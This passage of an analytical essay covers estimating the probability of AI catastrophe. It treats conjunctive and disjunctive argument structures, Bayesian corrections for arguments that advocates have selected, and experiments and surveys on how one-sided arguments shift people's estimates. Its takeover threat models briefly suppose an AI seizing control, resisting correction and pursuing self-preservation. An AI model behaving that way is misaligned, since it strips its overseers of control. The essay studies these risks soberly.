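Multiplying the steps is correct if catastrophe really needs all of them and each probability takes the earlier steps as given. The calculation for routes is correct if each route is enough by itself and the routes are independent. If people estimate each step or route separately and ignore the links between them, the true answer can lie anywhere in a wide range:

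| Structure | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps, 70% each | 17% | 0% | 70% |
| Five sufficient routes, 10% each | 41% | 10% | 50% |

The chance that every step holds rises to 70% if a single underlying cause decides all of them. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 10% if they all succeed or fail together, and 50% if at most one can succeed.

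The routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies, which could prevent misuse but also concentrate power. But effective institutions might reduce several risks at once.

Soares objected to multiplying the probabilities of steps because people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme figures and put each step somewhere near 50%. With n steps, the result tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the method. He also argued that later steps should become more likely once the earlier ones have happened, because they may all share a cause.

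Soares found a similar effect in his own answers. His probabilities for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated the six-step version, he got about 69%.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go right. His example was a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts, since AI has to arrive and then everyone has to die as a result. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. If each premise is 70% likely, the conclusion is 49% likely, compared with 17% for an argument with five such premises. But someone who gives the second premise 70% may have overlooked several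 things that would all have to go wrong for it to be true.

The bias can also raise an estimate. Soares pointed out that if an argument lists six separate routes to an outcome and people give each a probability near 50%, the outcome's probability comes to about 63 in 64. He was criticising a version of Carlsmith's argument that gives humanity several ways to survive, but a list of routes to disaster would inflate the chance of disaster in the same way. His *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) nevertheless lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He admits that these things are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities, but he thinks humanity is too incompetent for this to help much. The commenter titotal noticed that the list never states a crucial premise, that an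 early AI with bad goals would succeed in defeating humanity.

The forecaster Eli Lifland shares some of Soares's concern. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he worries that Carlsmith's layout leads readers to estimates that are too low, because it focuses more on avoiding catastrophe than on reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Erik Jenner, commenting on a survey that used Carlsmith's steps, said that a model built around separate routes to catastrophe would give much higher estimates and be just as wrong. He thinks the truth is in between.

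A formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines both structures. Transformative AI has to arrive (p₁) and take over (p₂). After that, catastrophe can follow because the AI has the wrong goals (p₃) or because it has good goals but resists correction (p₄):

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With illustrative values of 80%, 50%, 40% and 20%, the first route contributes 16% and the second about 5%, for a total of about 21%. Readers can then argue about each number separately, and about whether the formula leaves out any routes.

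### What a quick argument can establish

A quick argument can establish that a danger deserves study. Evolution shows that training for a result may not produce a mind that wants it, which is a good reason to examine what AI systems learn to want. The sceptics' arguments can likewise show that possible defences deserve study. If people often react in time, researchers should find out what kind of warning makes them act.

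Quick arguments can also justify a moderate change in an estimate. The sceptical post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* doubles the odds of catastrophe only once for all the general arguments together, because most of them rephrase the same idea. Starting from 13%, this gives 23% (the post mistakenly says 30%). Doubling the odds again for each argument would count the same idea more than once, like treating researchers who repeat one another as independent sources. AI Impacts warns that its own ten arguments often describe the same path to catastrophe in different terms.

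If the sceptics' quick arguments deserve equal weight, they would halve the odds, reducing 13% to 7%. Doubling or halving is a judgement, and someone could reasonably choose a larger factor. But moving from 13% to 95% would require evidence about 127 times more probable if catastrophe were coming than if it were not, and moving from 13% to LeCun's 0.01% would require evidence that favours safety by a factor of about 1,500. An analogy or a rule of thumb with well-known exceptions is not strong enough evidence for either move, so anyone with a figure near 0% or 100% needs evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.

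## How much an argument should count when someone selected it

Most arguments about AI reach people through someone who wants to persuade them, or through a community that repeats its best points and forgets the rest. Someone who simply doubles or halves their odds after hearing such an argument treats it as if it had reached them by chance. An ideal reasoner would correct for the selection, and the size of the correction can be surprising.

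### Why the speaker mentioned it

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, then a blue stamp the arguer points out is real evidence of a diamond. But a listener who takes each sign at face value could end up believing almost anything if the arguer has enough signs to choose from.

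Yudkowsky's solution is to consider how the speaker chose what to say as well as what the speaker said. His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so the report seems to have a likelihood ratio of 2³, or 8. Whether that is right depends on the speaker's rule:

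| How the speaker chose the flips | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three before seeing any results | 8 | 89% |
| Picked three heads at random, having seen at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the second rule, a coin that favours heads would produce such a report 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails would still produce one 70% of the time. Under the third, the other seven flips must have been tails. Advocates in the AI debate are probably closest to the second rule, because they mention points that help their case and would have found some whether or not they were right.

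Counting the arguments on each side has the same weakness. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calculates when a biased search could explain a lopsided count. Suppose a listener has heard 20 arguments that AI is dangerous and 5 that it is safe. If arguments for danger are four times as likely to reach the listener, an evenly split stock of arguments would typically produce that count. If they are eight times as likely, the count fits best with a stock in which arguments for safety outnumber those for danger two to one.

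### What a seller's silence reveals

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a suspicious listener can sometimes get the whole truth from an interested party. In his model, a salesperson can withhold any of the data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesperson does best by disclosing everything.

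To see why, suppose a product's test score is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, sellers with a 4 or 5 would publish their scores. The remaining scores average 2, so a seller with a 3 would publish too. The average then falls to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would also publish. Buyers can therefore conclude that anyone still silent has a 1.

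The result assumes that sellers can't lie, that publishing costs them nothing, and that buyers know what sellers want and can tell when something is missing. Milgrom left open what happens when buyers don't know how much data the seller has. Gao (2022) reports in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that later economists showed a seller with bad evidence can then pass for one who has none. Gao studied large datasets and found that people with a lot of data can gain by leaving out the discouraging part. People who have little data, or a good case, disclose everything and still suffer from the listener's suspicion.

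The AI debate fits some of these assumptions. Most arguments are public and easy to publish, and it is usually clear which side an advocate is on. But listeners don't know how many arguments people tried and dropped, and often nobody is deliberately withholding the missing ones. An engineer who found the case for AI risk absurd and left the debate isn't concealing anything. Listeners can't draw out that engineer's objections by being suspicious, so they have to estimate what is missing.

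Listening to a rival advocate can help, but may not be enough. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates does not generally bring out all the relevant information if the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need the competition.

### Ten passable arguments

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, then hears ten independent arguments that it will. Each argument seems twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Taking the arguments at face value raises the listener's estimate to 99%, just as reports from ten independent researchers would.

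Now suppose the arguments come from a community that has spent years looking for them. The listener thinks such a community would have found ten passable arguments with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125:

(1 to 9) × 1.125 = 1.125 to 9, or about 11%

Almost the whole case has disappeared, although the listener has not found a mistake in any of the ten arguments.

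The answer depends heavily on the assumed 0.8 probability that a false claim would have produced ten passable arguments, which nobody has measured. If that probability were only 0.3, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate would rise to 25%. Samotsvety's comparison with religious apologetics suggests the figure could be high, since able people have built elaborate cases for many incompatible doctrines. The calculation also gives an excellent argument no more weight than a passable one.

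### The best of twenty

We can account for quality by giving each argument a score for its strength. In this hypothetical example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false. True claims therefore tend to have better arguments, but the two sets of scores overlap a good deal.

A listener at 10% hears one randomly chosen argument, and it has a strength of 2. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first bell curve at 2 divided by the height of the second:

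e^(−(2 − 1)²/2) / e^(−(2 − 0)²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

The odds become 4.5 to 9, which is a probability of 33%.

Suppose instead that the listener knows the argument is the best of 20 independent ones. The other 19 must then all have scored below 2. Any one of them would do so with probability 0.841 if the claim were true and 0.977 if it were false, so the ratio becomes:

4.5 × (0.841/0.977)¹⁹ ≈ 4.5 × 0.058 ≈ 0.26

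The odds are now 0.26 to 9, so the listener's estimate falls to about 3%. The argument that earlier tripled the estimate now cuts it by more than two thirds, because the best of 20 arguments would have an average strength of about 2.9 if the claim were true and 1.9 if it were false. A strength of 2 is therefore roughly what a false claim would produce.

| Arguments the advocate chose from | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
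|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 24% |
| 11 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 3% |

Listeners rarely know the number of tries. Suppose this listener thinks it equally likely that the advocate had one argument or 20. Averaging the two ratios would give about 2.4, but that is a mistake. The listener has to average the heights of the curves for each hypothesis first and then divide:

(0.24 + 0.18) / (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.56

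That lowers the estimate to about 6%. The possibility of the larger search affects the estimate most because, if the claim is false, 20 tries are about 13 times as likely as one to produce a best argument of strength 2. A fairly good argument is therefore also some evidence that the advocate searched widely.

If the arguments share a premise, the case in the first example gets even weaker, but the chosen argument in the second counts for more. The ten arguments in the first may be worth little more than one. In the second, the advocate had fewer independent tries at finding a strong argument. If the 20 arguments fall into four groups, and the arguments within each group are equally strong because they rest on the same premise, the advocate has in effect chosen the best of four. The ratio is then 2.9 and the estimate rises to 24%.

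Even several good arguments can count against a claim if an advocate selected them from a larger set. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) gives an example in which an advocate presents four arguments, each slightly stronger than the average argument for a true claim. They support the claim if they are the best of six, with a ratio of 1.29, but count against it if they are the best of ten, with a ratio of 0.40.

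These sums assume that the advocate has presented the best arguments available. In a discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky explained that a listener's confidence should rise while the clever arguer is making points and drop when the arguer stops, because the listener learns only then that there are no more. Someone who has read a single article about AI risk, or heard one engineer's offhand reply to it, hasn't yet heard all the arguments for that side.

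### Reassurance from a company

A company that wants to keep building AI has as much reason to select its arguments as a group that wants to stop it. The same sums apply if the arguments are for safety and the numbers in the two examples are reversed. In every row below, the listener starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe:

| What the listener hears | Estimate at face value | Estimate after allowing for selection |
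|---|---|---|
| Ten passable arguments for danger | 99% | 11% |
| Ten passable arguments for safety | 0.01% | 9% |
| An argument for danger of strength 2, the best of 20 | 33% | 3% |
| An argument for safety of strength 2, the best of 20 | 2% | 30% |

Two people who start with the same estimate and believe everything their own side tells them can end up with estimates of 99% and 0.01%. If both allow for selection, they end up two percentage points apart. In the last row, a company presents a mediocre safety case, and a listener who thinks it is the best of 20 should become three times as worried.

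Companies can select test results as well as arguments. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study someone who runs one test in public and can then run others in private, publishing only the results that help their case. They cite drug companies as an example. Of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

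Suppose a public test leaves a regulator 50% confident that an AI model is safe. The company has a 50% chance of being able to run a private test that would settle the question, and it would publish only a good result. If the company publishes nothing, either the model is unsafe (probability 0.5), or it is safe and the company couldn't run the test (0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25). The regulator's confidence should therefore fall to 0.25/0.75, or 33%. A company that has a safe model but can't run the test loses credibility even though it has hidden nothing.

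Dai and colleagues show that this problem disappears if everyone knows the maximum number of extra tests the company could have run, because the company can then prove it has left nothing out by publishing that many results. For AI, an outside evaluator could do something similar by committing to a list of tests in advance and publishing every result. This works only if the company can't secretly run the same tests first and fix just the failures they reveal.

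### Why ignoring selected arguments is also a mistake

A listener who has learned all this may be tempted to ignore anything an advocate says. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows their own side's best arguments has no reason to think that a new argument from the other side conceals further points in their favour. The correction matters most for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only. (In experiments, people often fail to make it.)

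Ignoring an argument means giving it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which assumes that advocates can always make an equally good case for a false claim. *Clever arguments give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that convincing people of something false usually takes more than ordinary resources. If you find it easy to make a convincing case for false claims, you are probably convinced by the wrong things.

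Very strong arguments keep most of their force. In the second example, an argument of strength 3 that is the best of 20 has a ratio of about 8 and raises the estimate from 10% to 47%. If the listener had come across it by chance, the estimate would have risen to 58%. A valid proof would keep all of its force, because it can't be strong by luck.

Selected arguments can even be more informative than random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves that the best of many observations is a better guide than a single random one if errors follow a normal distribution and the listener knows the number of tries. Suppose the listener in the second example wants to accept only 5% of false claims. With one random argument, the listener should require a strength of at least 1.6 and will accept 26% of true claims. With the best of 20 arguments, the listener should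 require at least 2.8 and will accept 52% of true claims.

The advantage of a selected observation over a random one depends on how the errors are distributed. It reverses under an exponential distribution, in which large flukes are more common and the best of many observations is less predictable than a single one. Nobody knows which distribution better describes arguments about AI. A selected observation is also less useful when the reader doesn't know how many it was chosen from. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, shows that it can still be better than a random one in that case.

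*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) finds that when people choose which true story to tell, an ideal listener corrects for the choice and isn't misled on average. But extreme stories are a less precise guide to the truth than typical ones, so it can be reasonable to prefer a like-minded person with few stories to an opponent with many. This makes it harder to blame people in the AI debate for listening mostly to their own side, though they still have to allow for the stories that side leaves out.

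### Mixing in the chance that the argument is wrong

A listener who corrects for selection may still misjudge an argument. Sempere distinguishes the probability implied by a model or argument from an all-things-considered estimate, which also accounts for other people's views and the chance that the reasoning is wrong. His impression was that some of the most alarmed people skip these adjustments.

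Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their main concern was very low estimates, such as those for the risk that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

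The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose a listener thinks an argument about AI is 70% likely to be sound and would put the risk at 10% without it. If the argument gives 95%, the overall estimate is:

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 69.5%

The same calculation raises an argument's estimate of 0.01% to about 3%, but raises an estimate of 5% only to 6.5%. Extreme estimates in either direction therefore need reasoning that is very unlikely to contain a mistake.

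Selection also affects the 70%. In the same 1981 paper, Milgrom discusses the winner's curse, which means that whoever wins an auction has probably overestimated the value of the prize. Similarly, when a community selects the argument it finds most convincing, its members have probably overlooked more flaws in it than they would in an argument picked at random. A second argument for the same conclusion helps if its possible flaws are independent of the first one's. If each argument is 70% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is then only 9%, but it could be close to 30% if they share a doubtful premise.

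The hardest number to choose is the 10%, the estimate that remains if the argument fails. The formula pulls high estimates towards whatever the listener would believe without the argument, whereas Sempere thought that unknown factors should pull them towards 50%. If the listener's estimate without the argument were 50%, the 95% argument would give 81.5% overall and the 0.01% argument about 15%. Two people could agree about how trustworthy each argument is and still disagree about the risk because they started with different estimates.

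The median answer from a survey of AI researchers, which some people would use as this starting point, already partly reflects the same arguments, because many of the researchers have heard them. If an argument for danger turned out to be wrong, some researchers would presumably lower their estimates, so the right starting point would be below the median. It would be above the median if an argument for safety turned out to be wrong.

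## What experiments show about hearing one side

An ideal listener who heard only one side would allow for the arguments they hadn't heard. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with court cases and number puzzles. In the last few years, a few researchers have also tested arguments about AI risk on members of the public and experts.

### Half of a court case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students at San Jose State University short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative was suing a drugstore that had him arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. Others read only one side's arguments and guessed how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides' arguments had voted for the plaintiff.

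This should have been an easy test. With each case, the researchers reminded students who had read only one side that the jurors had seen more. Everyone read the same background summary, and the arguments added no facts to it, so a careful student could have guessed most of what the other side would say. In a later version, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers, each speaking for nearly four minutes.

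| What the students saw | Votes expected for the plaintiff, written cases | Votes expected for the plaintiff, video cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's arguments only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's arguments only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Leaning towards the side one has heard is sometimes reasonable. Someone who reads an unusually strong argument for the plaintiff should expect more votes for the plaintiff. But over many cases, strong and weak arguments should balance out, so the average guess should be about the same whichever side people heard. Instead, it differed by almost 3 votes in the written cases and by about 5 on video.

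The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those who had read one side should have given wider ranges, because they didn't know the other side's arguments. Their ranges were instead slightly narrower, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. Brenner and colleagues think people feel sure of a story when its parts agree with one another, as they usually do in one lawyer's story. Students who had read one side were no more accurate, despite their extra confidence. Those who had read only the defendant's side did as well as students who had read both, and those who had read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors.

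The lean ranged from half a vote in one written case to nearly six in another. It was largest where both sides had persuasive arguments and the jurors were closely split. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but if it holds more widely, hearing only one side should matter a lot on a subject like AI risk.

The students had little reason to try hard, since they took part for course credit and earned nothing for accuracy. They were also predicting other people's votes, which isn't quite the same as forming their own beliefs. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) came closer to testing belief formation in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school or stay separate. In a control group that read three arguments for each option and one neutral point, 55% recommended merging.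 About 88% of people who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with about 23% of those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

The one-sided readers felt as well informed as the control group did and were slightly more confident (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Unlike the students in the court cases, they had no warning that anything was missing.

Half of the people who had read only one side then read the remaining arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first opinions would be hard to reverse, but about a third of this group changed their recommendation, which brought support for merging back to roughly the control group's level. Their confidence also fell a little. This is encouraging, though they read the other side's arguments within minutes, and the school was invented. A person who has held a view about AI for years, and whose friends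 share it, has more to lose by changing their mind.

### Why people leave out what they can't see

People may know something is missing but be unable to work out how to allow for it, or they may never think about it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) designed a game to tell these two explanations apart.

A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for guessing the average. They first saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had chosen. It showed numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Everyone knew these rules and had to pass a test on them before playing.

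In one round, most participants saw 130, 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70:

(130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 ≈ 103

The median guess was 110, compared with 103 in a control group that saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number.

Over all eight rounds, participants' answers were on average about halfway between the right answer and the simple average of the numbers they saw. This is misleading because, among the roughly half of participants who used a consistent method, nearly nine in ten either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them. If arguments work the same way, an audience that has heard one side may contain some people who discount it properly and others who accept it at face value, with few in between.

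Enke's evidence favours the second explanation. When he asked participants directly what numbers above or below 100 would average, almost 80% got it right, so most of them could do the sum. Practice rounds in which they learned the true answers didn't help, but a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown did. On a scale from 0 (the correct answer) to 1 (the plain average of the numbers shown), the hint cut the median error from 0.5 to 0.1. The mean fell only from 0.5 to 0.3, so some people still ignored the hidden numbers.

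Participants also ignored the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to add up, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out. Following an argument about AI takes far more effort than averaging six numbers, and nobody tells listeners what rule determines which arguments they hear. Both differences suggest that people do worse outside the laboratory. But most people interested in AI risk know that it has critics, whereas nobody reminded Enke's participants of what they had missed.

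### Asking about the other side

Brenner and colleagues tested a similar reminder on 149 Stanford students, each of whom read one side of two of the court cases. Half of the students only guessed the jury's vote, and their guesses differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side they had read. The other half first ticked a box to say whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap to 2.7 votes.

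The students who answered the question rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. So the trouble was that students didn't think about the other side unless asked, not that they thought badly of it. Some may have taken the question as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even so, the remedy is easy to use and doesn't require knowing the missing arguments. A reader who has just finished a persuasive essay on AI catastrophe, or a company's account of why its models are safe, can ask how good the best reply would probably be before settling on an estimate.

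Warning people about the speaker may also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which participants gave an opinion, talked with a chatbot that was trying to change it, and gave their opinion again. Some saw a general warning first, and in one study a third group also learned about the chatbot's motives. The warning gave people some protection against being persuaded.

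But a warning could make people resist good arguments along with bad ones, so their resistance doesn't show that their beliefs are more accurate. Someone who estimates the strength of the missing side still gives some weight to the argument they heard. The researchers also knew the chatbot's motives because they had chosen them, whereas in the AI debate each side would write a different warning.

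### When a weak case backfires

People don't always take an advocate's case at face value. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, ran four experiments in which participants heard both sides of a dispute, one after the other. Some of the second cases were weak, though other people who judged them separately thought they gave their own side a little support. Hearing one of these weak cases often made participants more confident that the first side was right, especially when the first case was strong.

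McKenzie and colleagues explain this by suggesting that listeners expect an advocate to pick the best points available, so they hold the case to a high standard and count it against the advocate's side if it falls short. When participants could see that a weak case was unbiased, it moved them toward the position it supported. An ideal listener would correct for an advocate's selection of points in much the same way.

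Weak evidence for a claim can make people doubt it even when they hear no opposing case. The cognitive scientist Philip Fernbach and two colleagues ran five experiments in which people read weak evidence for some outcome. For example, some read that more troops were going to Afghanistan, which should make it more stable. They then thought the outcome less likely than people who had read nothing. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) attributes such reversals to listeners' reasoning about why a speaker chose that evidence. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors compare them to faint praise, as when a reference mentions only that James is punctual and the reader wonders about his other qualities. They found that a version of Bayes' theorem that accounts for what a speaker left unsaid fits people's answers well, so the drop in belief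 can be reasonable.

These findings seem to contradict the court cases, in which people leaned towards whatever they had read. Probably, listeners consider that an advocate has chosen what to present when the case is disappointing, but forget this when the case is strong. A poor argument for AI catastrophe may therefore reassure people, and a company's weak answer to a question about safety may alarm them. Listeners don't make the same correction for well-made cases, which come from practised advocates.

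### Arguments for AI risk, tried on the public

AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds in 2024 and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants gave their P(doom), read one short argument that AI is dangerous, rated how compelling it was, and gave their P(doom) again. Their first answers had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%.

In the first round, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate after reading an argument for danger, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled the organisers until they noticed that they had printed counterarguments underneath. They removed the counterarguments from later rounds, and estimates then rose overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by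 about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

The first result is unlikely to be due to chance. If people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. But the organisers compared rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments, so something else that changed between rounds could have contributed. In the main round, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. That result is weaker than it looks, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 15 tries.

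The poll also included a dummy argument, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third highest for how compelling people found it and third lowest for raising estimates. So the real arguments mostly did slightly better at changing people's estimates and no better at seeming persuasive. Some of the changes probably came from asking the same question twice. For example, people's answers moved more often in both directions when they used a slider, because it is hard to hit the same spot again.

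In the AI Impacts poll, an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates. One reader suggested that this was because it mentioned a figure of 5%, which was lower than most participants' own estimates, and they moved towards it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, dangerous tools and the speed of change. The argument from a smarter species ranked lower. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy and didn't check the data carefully, so these rankings could easily change if the poll were repeated.

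*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in the United States and Britain with far more participants, 10,800 in total. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read only about present harms or only about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about humanity's survival raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points in the two experiments that measured this on a five-point scale.

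A minute or two of reading had a small but fairly solid effect. In the last experiment, the effect was 0.31 points on a ten-point scale and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The question also didn't separate what AI could do from what it probably will do, so the answers can't be converted into a P(doom).

The group that read only about benefits comes closest to a test of reassurance in these studies. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and their article concentrates on the alarming headlines. Indirect evidence suggests that reassurance works about as well as alarm. In the study of the failing school, the two sets of arguments shifted people 33 points one way and 32 the other. The counterarguments in AI Impacts' first round were a few lines of reassurance, and they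 seem to have outweighed the argument printed above them.

### A lecture at Harvard

The Harvard audience that gave Kestin and Soares high estimates had come to hear Soares speak. In March 2026 he talked for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

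The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% if one takes the middle of each. This makes the change look bigger than it was. Most people, 61%, chose the same band both times. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers to the subject accounted for much of the rise:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
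|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about the arguments.)

No self-described expert raised their estimate, but the drop among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to use the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. A simpler explanation is that experts had already heard the arguments. An argument can only change someone's mind the first few times they hear it, and this would explain the whole pattern in the table whether the argument was good or bad.

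The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among those who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and growing confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but growing confidence doesn't show that people had heard enough. In the court cases and the school study, people who had read half of the arguments were more confident than people who had read them all.

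The study had no control group, and without a follow-up it is unknown how long the change lasted. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Some people may also have felt they ought to report a higher number after listening for an hour, although the survey was anonymous.

The Harvard event included some counterarguments, but a practised speaker could answer each one on the spot, and most people raised their estimates. In the AI Impacts poll, readers saw counterarguments that nobody answered, and most of those who changed their estimates lowered them. Who gets the last word may matter as much as whether the other side is heard at all.

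### Experts who know less and worry less

If hearing the case for danger raises people's estimates, some experts may be sceptical only because they have never come across it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of the term.

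The less familiar experts were with the ideas, the less worried they tended to be. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with one answer accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other.

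Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The argument filter would produce the same correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity, but with scepticism as the cause, because sceptics who leave the discussion early never learn its vocabulary.

The make-up of the sample strengthens this second possibility. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. They know these terms because of their work, and they rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the other experts, the differences between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowledge and worry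 were unrelated among the other 91%.

Field also ran an experiment that could have helped separate the two. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects despite their very different tones.

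If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, a clear statement by Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, should have had some effect. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people little about a subject. A better test would be to teach the main ideas, and the main objections to them, to a random half of a large group of machine learning researchers, then ask the whole group for their estimates some months later. If the half who took the course ended up more worried than the rest, that would be good evidence for Field's explanation.

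Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### From one exposure to many

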